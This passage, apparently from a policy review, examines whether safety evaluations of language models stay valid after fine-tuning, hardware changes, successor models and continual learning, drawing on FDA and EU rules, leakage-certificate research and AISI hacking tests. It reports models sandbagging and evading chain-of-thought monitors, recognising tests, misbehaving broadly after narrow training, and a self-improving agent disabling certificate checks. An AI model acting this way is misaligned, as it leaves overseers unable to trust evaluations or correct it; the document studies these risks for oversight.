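The move to accelerator B is the easiest change to overlook because none of these rules or proposals lists a new chip as a reason for a new evaluation. The developer might therefore not compare the two chips. If the new chip is much cheaper to run, the Code's reference to increased computing time could apply.

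## Can developers get updates approved in advance?

Makers of medical devices can already get updates approved in advance in the United States. They submit a list of planned changes with the device, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both, they can make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. Both arrangements rely on an update changing little beyond what the developer declared, but recent experiments on language models show that ordinary updates change much more.

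### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews as part of the application for the device. The agency explains what a plan for AI software should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts:

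- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

A plan can cover changes that engineers make by hand and changes that the software makes automatically as it learns.

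The FDA recommends keeping plans narrow, with only a "limited number" of modifications, each described specifically (FDA Law Blog, *Small Change*, 2025). A manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation for a significant change outside the plan, or for a listed change that misses its pass mark. Releasing such a change without authorisation would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA could ask a court to have it seized or to stop its sale.

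American law also limits how far devices can drift through a series of planned changes. Manufacturers bring many new devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has since changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The EU Code of Practice has no equally clear rule for chains of safe reference models.

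The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used its plan to update the software. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (how reliably it detected the disease) and specificity (how reliably it ruled the disease out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The update also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

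It is unclear how many devices have a plan. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, but the total includes devices both with and without a plan.

Fibresolve answers one question about one disease, so a test of its sensitivity and specificity covers most of what it does. A similar test of the fictional model M after medical fine-tuning would cover its medical answers but miss any change in how it responds to requests about explosives.

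### Article 43(4) of the AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the law's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the EU market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

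The exemption could therefore cover a diagnostic product built on M, but not M itself.

Usama and Qadir (2026) observe in *Where Did the Update Go?* that the American and European exemptions both depend on evidence that an update changed behaviour only where its developer declared it would. They knew of no method for producing such evidence for language models, so they developed one and tested whether ordinary updates would pass.

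### Envelopes, footprints and leakage

Before training an update, the developer declares an *envelope* E, the set of inputs on which it intends to change the model's decisions. The envelope could be "medical questions", together with a fixed rule or an AI judge for deciding which questions are medical. After training, the developer gives the old and new models the same inputs and compares their decisions. For each input *x*,

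Δ(x) = 1 if the two models decide differently, and 0 if they decide alike

The *footprint* is the set of inputs on which the decision changed:

F = {x : Δ(x) = 1}

*Leakage* is the share of inputs outside the envelope on which it changed:

λ = P(Δ(x) = 1 | x ∉ E)

Suppose 184 of 1,000 requests are medical, and the update changes the decision on 41 of them and on 81 of the other 816. The footprint contains 122 requests, leakage is 81/816, or 9.9%, and only about a third of the changed decisions (41/122) lie inside the envelope. Usama and Qadir measured rates close to these for a medical update to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

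The calculation only compares two models, so it doesn't require the right answers. Leakage therefore includes changes that a count of negative flips would miss, such as improvements and switches from one wrong answer to another. The developer would need a separate test to show that the changes inside the envelope were good ones.

The developer must fix the envelope before training. Otherwise it could train the update, see which decisions had changed, and draw the envelope around them, so leakage would always be zero. To prevent this, the developer publishes a hash of the envelope's exact description before training and reveals the description later. A developer could still cheat by declaring a very large envelope, since one that covers every input also has zero leakage. A certificate should therefore state what share of requests the envelope covers.

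The hash should also cover the largest acceptable leakage. The researchers left this limit out of their own commitments, so they had to apply a stricter statistical test.

### How far narrow updates reach

Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of updates on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. They tested them mainly on a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. A model's decision was the answer letter it considered most likely. The updates resembled requests a business might make:

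- The medical and legal updates each used 2,000 questions from the field.
- The policy update taught the model to file science and technology news under "Business".
- The editing update replaced 400 facts with false ones.

Most of the changes fell outside the declared envelopes. The standard update method was LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. With LoRA, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and policy updates were inside the envelope. Numerical noise explains little of this. Running the unmodified 7-billion-weight Qwen model with a different batch size, which alters how the chip rounds numbers, changed 0.7% of its decisions, whereas the medical update had leakage of 9.9%.

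Accuracy scores did not show the problem. On questions outside medicine, the updated Qwen model was 1.1 percentage points more accurate, but 7.7% of its answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The policy update partly taught the models a rule about option letters instead of news categories. In the news dataset, "Business" was always option C and "Science/Technology" was always option D. The update worked as intended on news, but 82–84% of the decisions it changed elsewhere also moved to C. Shuffling the options during training cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still about ten times the noise level.

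It would be hard for a developer to declare a more accurate envelope, because the subject of an update was a poor guide to which decisions would change outside its intended scope. An AI judge that knew the intended scope predicted these changes about as well as guessing. A short trial run of the update predicted them much better, but the developer would still have had to declare 19–40% of all inputs in advance to keep leakage to 5%. A regulator would have little reason to approve an envelope that large.

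### Anchoring an update to the old model

Across the 256 variants, leakage closely followed how far an update shifted the model's probabilities on inputs outside the envelope. The measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If *g* is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its two favourite answers, the update can change the decision only if

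KL ≥ g²/2

When the old model gives its top two answers 51% and 49%, a divergence of 0.0002 could be enough to change which one comes first. When it gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence must be at least 0.32, or 1,600 times as large. Small updates therefore mostly change decisions where the old model's top two answers were almost equally likely.

Most of the usual ways to limit an update failed because they did not control this shift directly. Training less, for example, reduced leakage but also removed much of the intended change. The approach that worked best, *anchoring*, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

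L = L_task + β × E[KL(p_old ‖ p_new)]

L_task measures how well the model has learned the update. The second term is the average divergence from the old model on a separate set of unlabelled questions, and β sets the term's weight. Anchoring mainly limits changes on inputs outside the training examples, whereas positive-congruent training applies a similar penalty to the training examples themselves.

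| LoRA update | Qwen, 7 billion weights: ordinary | Qwen: anchored | Llama, 8 billion weights: ordinary | Llama: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary LoRA updates to these two models qualified for a certificate that leakage was below 5%. Anchored versions of all three updates did qualify on both models, after 200 to 1,750 inputs, although the medical updates needed a stronger penalty than the one in the table. The result held when the researchers retrained the updates and tested them on questions they had set aside, and it also held for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. However, anchored updates to the Mistral model failed to qualify for a 5% certificate in most trials.

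Anchoring preserved the large intended changes, such as the policy update's refiling of news, but reduced a smaller one. On the full set of medical questions, ordinary training improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while anchored training improved it by 1.5 to 2.2 points. A hospital that had paid for the update might reasonably object to losing roughly a third of the improvement.

The method also protects only the kind of output it trains on. After the researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, 36.3% of its short factual answers changed in substance. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced this only to 29.4%, but adding written questions to the anchor set cut it to 12.3%.

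The certificates did not work for open-ended chat, which is how most people use a general-purpose model. Usama and Qadir gave the Qwen and Llama models 2,000 ordinary chat prompts, and another model judged whether two responses had the same content. Running the unchanged models with a different batch size altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's. The ordinary medical update altered 42% and 51%. Anchoring reduced these figures to 24% and 32%, but the researchers could not show that any version leaked less than 5%, or even 10%, because the variation from batch size alone exceeded both limits. They did not check the judge against human readers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

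Model-serving software that gives the same answer at every batch size would remove the noise caused by varying batch sizes. A certificate could instead limit how much an update changes the model's answers beyond that noise, but nobody has worked out how to issue one.

### How many inputs a certificate needs

Suppose an update's true leakage is 5%. The chance that *n* random inputs from outside the envelope all show no change is 0.95ⁿ. A developer that sees no changes can claim with 95% confidence that leakage is below 5% once

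0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 59. But the developer must choose 59 in advance and look at the result only once. If the developer keeps checking as results arrive and stops when they look good, a bad update gets many chances to pass. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated a standard bound after every five inputs. This method passed 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, when it should have passed no more than 5%.

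Their own bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. With no changes observed, it requires

(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 158 inputs. Most of the extra cost comes from a useful feature of the bound: it can certify whatever level of leakage the data support. If the developer commits to the 5% limit beforehand, a second test in the paper needs at most 72 inputs and also allows continuous checking.

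These are the smallest possible samples. Real updates usually change some outside decisions, and the required sample size rises quickly as true leakage approaches the limit. Even so, a few thousand inputs cost little to run, and nobody has to grade the answers.

### Adding up four updates

Certificates for successive updates can be combined, but both the leakage and the uncertainty accumulate. If ℓ_t is the share of all requests that update *t* changes outside its own envelope, then after T updates

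P(decision differs from the original, outside every envelope) ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

Suppose four updates each have a certificate for 5% leakage at 95% confidence. In the worst case, each update affects a different set of requests, so the fourth version could differ from the original on 20% of requests that no envelope covered. The chance that at least one of the four certificates is wrong could also be as high as 20%.

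Reducing the uncertainty takes little extra testing. If the developer allows each of four certificates an error probability of 1.25%, the total is at most 5%. Each update then needs 188 inputs instead of 158, if the developer observes no changes. A developer that doesn't know how many updates it will release can allow a smaller error probability each time. Usama and Qadir use about 3.0%, 0.8%, 0.3% and 0.2% for the first four, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many updates follow.

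More testing cannot reduce the leakage itself. At 5% per update, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. A developer that released an update every two weeks would reach that point in 40 weeks.

The researchers also applied medical, legal, policy and editing updates one after another. Without anchoring, the final Qwen model differed from the original on 19.0% of requests outside all four envelopes, and the final Llama model on 41.1%. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. Adding up the separate certificates gave limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the final model directly with the original gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. This supports the Japanese certification body's advice to compare each new version with the original as well as its predecessor.

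The envelopes also accumulate. Together, the four in this experiment covered about 41% of the test questions, and the combined limit does not apply to those questions. A developer could keep every leakage certificate valid while the guarantee covered fewer and fewer of its users' questions.

### Certifying a region of weights

A leakage audit takes place after training, so it can reject an update but cannot promise beforehand that the update will pass. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a guarantee of that kind. They calculate a region of possible weights around the current model in which every version meets a chosen requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If θ is the model's weights, φ measures its errors and δ is the limit, a region T qualifies when

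E[φ(θ′)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

The developer can then train on any data by any method, as long as the final weights stay inside the region T. This would suit advance approval well, because a regulator could approve T once.

The calculation has three main steps:

1. The software gives each weight a range of allowed values. Together the ranges form a box with one dimension per weight.
2. It passes the ranges through the network, layer by layer, to find the worst output that any combination of weights could produce. For example, if a unit adds two inputs, 2 and 1, after multiplying them by weights in the ranges 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.4 to 0.6, its output must lie between 2.2 and 2.8.
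3. It widens the box as far as it can while the worst case still meets the requirement.

If later training moves a weight outside its range, the software sets it to the nearest allowed value.

The requirement concerns average performance on future inputs, but the developer can test only a sample, so it must leave a margin. With 1,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the paper's formula for bounded scores gives a margin of √(ln 20/2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate below 5%, the developer must show that the worst version in the box errs on at most 1.1% of the examples.

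The method has so far worked on small networks or small parts of larger ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a network with two small convolutional layers and one further layer to recognise handwritten digits. For colour photographs, they used ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, but after the first task they updated only its final layer. They also updated hate speech and product review classifiers that take their input from language models.

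The main obstacle is the network's depth. The calculated ranges grow wider with each layer because the method allows for combinations of values that could never occur together. In a deep network, the early layers may be allowed so little change that they are almost fixed. The researchers say their method could in principle apply to a model of any size, but acknowledge that useful guarantees for large models require careful design. Nothing in their experiments suggests that a developer could soon compute a useful region for a model like M.

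Even a large region would guarantee only the written requirement. The experiments used average accuracy, and a model could meet that requirement while starting to answer a few very dangerous requests.

### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Developers have particular reason to worry about safety training. Usama and Qadir cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can erode it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the person doing it has no harmful intent. Usama and Qadir also cite Betley and colleagues, who found that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly. In the best-known example, models trained to write computer code with hidden security flaws began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

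Newer measurements show milder effects on refusals. Usama and Qadir gave their medically fine-tuned models 720 unsafe prompts. The update changed whether the models refused for 1.4–2.1% of the prompts, compared with 0.3–1.0% when the unchanged models were re-run. The changes went in both directions, so the updates did not clearly weaken refusals overall. The models were trained on ordinary medical exam questions, and other data might do more damage. Anchoring, which greatly reduced leakage on multiple-choice questions, made no measurable difference to refusals.

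An overall leakage figure can also hide severe damage to one kind of request. One version of the editing update, anchored and trained only on false facts, leaked just 5.3% on Qwen but changed about nine in ten decisions on a set of questions about facts closely related to the edited ones. If requests about weapons make up 0.1% of M's traffic, an update could change every refusal of those requests and add only 0.1 percentage points to the leaked share of all requests. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring and certifying the important kinds of request separately.

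The requests in the audit must also resemble those the model will receive in service. If a kind of request is ten times as common in service as it was in the audit, its contribution to the leaked share can grow tenfold. Attackers can raise that contribution much further, because they choose which requests to send.

### Medical fine-tuning of M

Change (d), fine-tuning M on medical questions, has a clear purpose and a narrow subject, which favor advance approval, but it could also change M's answers outside medicine. In models of several sizes, ordinary medical updates changed 7–16% of decisions outside medicine, and the developer could not have predicted which ones from a description of the update. On this evidence, a declaration that only M's medical answers will change should not be enough to carry over the old evaluation.

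Advance approval is much more reasonable for a product with a fixed set of outputs, such as software that uses M to sort patients into four levels of urgency. The developer could declare the envelope, anchor the update and use a few thousand unlabelled cases to certify leakage. It would still have to test the medical decisions themselves, as Fibresolve's maker did.

If M is used as a general chatbot, the developer should repeat the refusal and safeguard tests in full. As with a move to a new chip, a 5% limit would be too loose for the most dangerous requests. To show with 95% confidence that an update changes fewer than one in 1,000 refusals, the developer would need to test 2,995 relevant requests and find no changes, or about 12,400 under the bound that allows continuous checking. Re-running an unchanged model altered up to 1% of refusals in the experiments, so M would probably fail this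 test even without an update unless the developer first made its answers repeatable. The developer should also repeat the dangerous-capability tests in biology, because medical training could add relevant knowledge. It could reasonably use a smaller sample to retest subjects far from medicine, such as hacking, if M had scored far below the level of concern.

A leakage certificate would not mean that M is safe, because a dangerous answer that stays the same after an update does not count as leakage. Anchoring would train the new version to keep giving that answer. Usama and Qadir say the main risk of their method is that people will read "certified" as "safe".

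## What does an evaluation of one model generation say about the next?

A leakage certificate compares two versions that should be nearly alike. But developers build a successor to be more capable, so the old tests most likely to stop applying are those for dangerous abilities. The best public record of how quickly this happens is for hacking, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run the same simulated attacks on successive models.

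### Why "cannot" is the least durable finding

To show that a model can complete a dangerous task, testers need one success. To show that it cannot, they would have to rule out every method that anyone might use. If *E* is the set of available methods, including prompts, tools, extra training and computing budgets, then

the model can do the task if at least one method in *E* succeeds

the model cannot do the task if every method in *E* fails

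Testers try only a few of these methods, and *E* grows as people invent new ones and computing gets cheaper. Even if nobody changes the model, this growth can turn "cannot" into "can", but never the reverse. A successor adds a second reason to doubt a "cannot", because methods that failed on its predecessor may work on it.

Small samples weaken the finding further. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%.

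Findings that a model *can* do something carry over better, though not perfectly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. For safety purposes, a regulator loses little by assuming that a successor can do whatever the old model could.

### From half an attack to a whole one

AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

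AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model under the same name. The newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If both had the same success rate, a gap of at least three successes in either direction could occur about 26% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real, and AISI concludes that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates. A certificate that named only "Mythos Preview" would have covered both checkpoints.

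A small improvement in reliability can produce a large jump in complete attacks. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, the steps are independent and one mistake ends the attack. Its chance of finishing 32 steps is

p³²

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real agents can retry a failed step, so this is only a rough model. But it explains how evaluators could see steady progress on short tasks and still be surprised by the first complete attack.

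The ability also spread beyond the companies that had it first. On 23 July 2026, British and American government evaluators published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses that assessment, concludes that the ability to autonomously attack weakly defended company networks is no longer confined to a few closed models. A risk assessment that relied on the providers of closed models to block such attacks would therefore have become outdated within months, even if those providers had changed nothing.

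### OpenAI's Critical level and AISI's hardest test

OpenAI's own classification changed just as fast. In February 2026 it began treating a new model as "High" for cybersecurity. Seven months later, on 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

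On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulation set in the network of a fictional research company. The network has three separately administered parts and automated protection on each machine, and AISI did not plant a route for attackers to find. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to recover an administrator's password hash, a value that can unlock the research network.

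| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older Sol failed every run, while its successor, Astra, succeeded in every run it completed. Sol's results would not have predicted Astra's. AISI stresses that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.

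The test was also easier than AISI intended. A faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in defences because it worked badly in the simulation, and no security team was watching for intruders. These conditions make the result weaker evidence about real companies. Sol and Astra probably faced the same network, in which case the conditions explain less of the gap between them.

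Other tests gave more reassuring results. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) concluded that the systems it tested were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied widely between runs, and they struggled with long attacks. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, found that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. It also found almost no improvement in avoiding detection, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. The targets differed from AISI's, so December's result doesn't refute either paper's findings. But it shows why a certificate should name the targets tested instead of declaring that a model cannot attack "hardened systems".

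After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### How a result ages while the weights stay the same

Inference computing, the computation a model uses while working on a task, has the best-measured effect. An agent with a larger token budget can explore for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular tested this by giving models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

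Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled:

s(B) ≈ s₀ + k × log₂(B/B₀)

Here s₀ is the success rate at the original budget B₀, B is the new budget, and *k* is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. With a limit of 10%, this model would count as safe at the smaller budget and dangerous at the larger one, although its weights are the same.

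The Last Ones shows the same effect. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no token budget at which performance stopped improving. A score that is still rising when the test ends is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

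Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones do. A comparison that uses little computing can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. This is a serious problem for the light-weight benchmarks in the EU Code of Practice, which developers can use to claim that a new model is similarly safe to an old one.

A larger computing budget doesn't always help. AISI found that models' scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, stopped improving within their usual budgets, and it cites work by METR suggesting that the gains may not hold for all programming tasks. Extra computing seems to help most when the agent can check its own progress, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. Findings about hacking therefore probably become outdated sooner than findings about medical advice.

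Testing one task with a large token budget is affordable, but testing many is expensive. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. But agents need more computing for tasks that take people longer, and a task that takes a person a week can require billions of tokens. At roughly the price per token of the Zero Energy runs, one attempt using a billion tokens would cost about $2,300, and ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $2.3 million.

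New software around the model can have a similar effect. AISI gave its agents a tool that compresses their record of earlier work, so that they could keep track of a long task and make use of the larger budgets. An attacker who had better software, had more patience, or guided the agent by hand could do better than AISI did. AISI has not measured how much Astra could help a human attacker.

Developers also put existing models into new products. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Tests of a model that answers one request and stops may miss what it does when it runs continuously, so a new product of this kind should trigger re-evaluation even if the weights have not changed.

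### When the test stops measuring the difference

A test is *saturated* when the best models score too high for their results to distinguish them. AISI measures hacking ability partly by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Its test suite has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI could therefore no longer measure how long a task had to be before these models began to fail.

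AISI keeps the low limit to compare old and new models. Without it, success rates are too high for the calculation to work. Evaluators must therefore choose between a test that understates new models' abilities and one whose results can't be compared with older ones.

METR has had similar trouble with its own time horizons, which are based on software tasks. In June 2026 it published three incompatible figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. If a rule had required re-evaluation above a fixed time horizon, it would have been unclear whether the rule applied to that model.

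OpenAI has retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models scored too highly on them. It warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the newest ones, because its policies, test questions and grading methods change. The scores that a new card lists for older models may also come from later versions of those models. A regulator comparing two system cards could therefore think safety had changed when only the test had.

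Running both models on the new test avoids this mistake, but it means retesting instead of carrying over the earlier result, since the old model's published score is no longer evidence by itself.

Models can also recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported training models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from users. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. If a successor recognises tests more often, it could score better than its predecessor without behaving better in use.

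Testers look for this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

OpenAI reports that the evasion happened mainly in tests that asked for it, and that Astra broke safety and security rules less often overall than Sol. It also found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside apparently unrelated text. But the evasion still makes a clean result less reassuring. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model is deliberately underperforming, and their monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor would catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would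 catch only half in the successor's case, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 2.6%, roughly five times as high.

### Systems that learn while people use them

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Some researchers are working on *continual learning*, in which a model updates its weights from its conversations with users. Evaluators would then have no fixed version to certify.

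*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, describes a fictional programming assistant that passes its tests and then learns for six months. It might learn methods of attack from legitimate security researchers. It might also learn to give in whenever somebody objects to a refusal, because users who object often have good reasons. Neither change requires a malicious user or a decision by the developer.

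Oxford AIGI describes an evaluation of a model that keeps learning as having a half-life, but nobody has measured how quickly the evidence would become unreliable. The group proposes logging what the model learns and setting a *drift bound*, a limit on how far the model can change from the tested version before it needs a new evaluation. It also suggests separating the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn, although developers do not yet know how to do this reliably.

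A model that is tested continuously may learn to pass the tests if it also learns from them. The developer could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test data out of the live model's training. It could then compare that copy directly with the version evaluators originally tested. Adding up the leakage limits for each update would not work, because at 5% per update, the limits for a model updated daily would total 100% after 20 days, leaving no guarantee.

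Oxford AIGI acknowledges that continual learning is not yet used at scale in frontier models and may be far off. Systems that rewrite their own instructions already raise a milder version of the problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which one AI agent improved another. Some practice tasks used websites with security certificates that did not come from a recognised authority. The improving agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, and later versions inherited it. These versions wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

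An ordinary certificate can cover a system whose instructions and memory change if the developer freezes them at intervals and treats each saved state as a version. If a system's weights change constantly, its certificate would have to cover the limits on its learning, how it is monitored, and whether the tested version can be restored. Regulators have little basis for issuing such a certificate until researchers can measure drift reliably.

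### Could forecasts extend a result's life?

Overall progress can be steady even when scores on particular tests jump suddenly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, has found fairly steady trends in aggregate capability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's analysis of METR's data on software tasks gave a doubling time of 4.2 months.

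If progress continues at such a rate, a regulator could estimate when models will become dangerous and let old results stand until shortly before then. Suppose the fictional model M is among the most capable models available. Its tested horizon is *h*, the dangerous level is *H*, and the doubling time is *d*. If the test understates M's horizon by a factor of *m*, the time left is

T = d × log₂(H/(m × h))

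The factor *m* acts as a safety margin. AISI's measurements suggest that it should be large. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. If M's tested horizon is 1 hour and the dangerous level is 16, the forecasts are:

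| Doubling time | Margin for a low test budget | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, AISI's estimate in November 2025 | None | 32 months |
| 4.7 months, its estimate in February 2026 | None | 19 months |
| 4.7 months | Sevenfold | 5.6 months |
| 2.9 months | Sevenfold | 3.5 months |

Three months of new data would thus have shortened the forecast by 13 months, before any margin. With the margin, the old result might stay valid through one or two small updates but perhaps not through the next generation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's earlier trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

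Forecasts of particular achievements have been less accurate. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and two did. It had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. The faulty router setting may explain part of the error, because AISI had made its prediction about a harder test. Even so, AISI has unusually good access to frontier models and still underestimated them, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

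AISI has been more cautious about models with downloadable weights. It found that they had narrowed the gap with the frontier in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests, but warned that the narrowing was not a basis for predicting whether they would match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Attempts to predict a successor's performance from smaller models, or from the computing used to train it, have had mixed results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that performance on practical tasks is much noisier and harder to predict than the loss that training directly minimises. Under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple curve as the computing used in training grows. But further training after this stage can shift results substantially, so models with similar computing can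 perform very differently. The curve is least dependable when data, methods and later training change, and a frontier developer changes all of these between generations.

Researchers may predict a new ability better if they know what happens inside a model before the ability appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. It examined the simple ability to detect that a random sequence was repeating and copy what came next. Before this ability appeared, parts of the model began attending to the previous token.

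After about 1.07 billion training tokens, the models could barely copy, but this early sign had already reached about ten times its starting level. The ability to copy appeared abruptly by the next stage of training the researchers examined. In four of five sets of models, the early sign gave an earlier warning than a threshold based on the models' ordinary prediction errors, and it never came after the ability had appeared. The researchers' registered prediction failed because the early sign led by more than they expected and the ordinary errors also worked better than expected.

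This is encouraging evidence that an abrupt change can be predictable. But the largest of these models had only 410 million weights, and the researchers already knew which internal sign to look for. To predict an abrupt change in a model's ability at hacking or weapons design, somebody would first have to find such a sign and show that it works in much larger models.

### The successor to M

A finding that M could not do something dangerous should not carry over to change (e), a successor from a new training run. The developer should repeat the dangerous-capability tests before release, with budgets large enough for scores to level off, or at least larger than a plausible attacker's. It should also repeat the behavioural and safeguard tests, and check whether testers can detect deliberate underperformance in the successor as well as they could in M.

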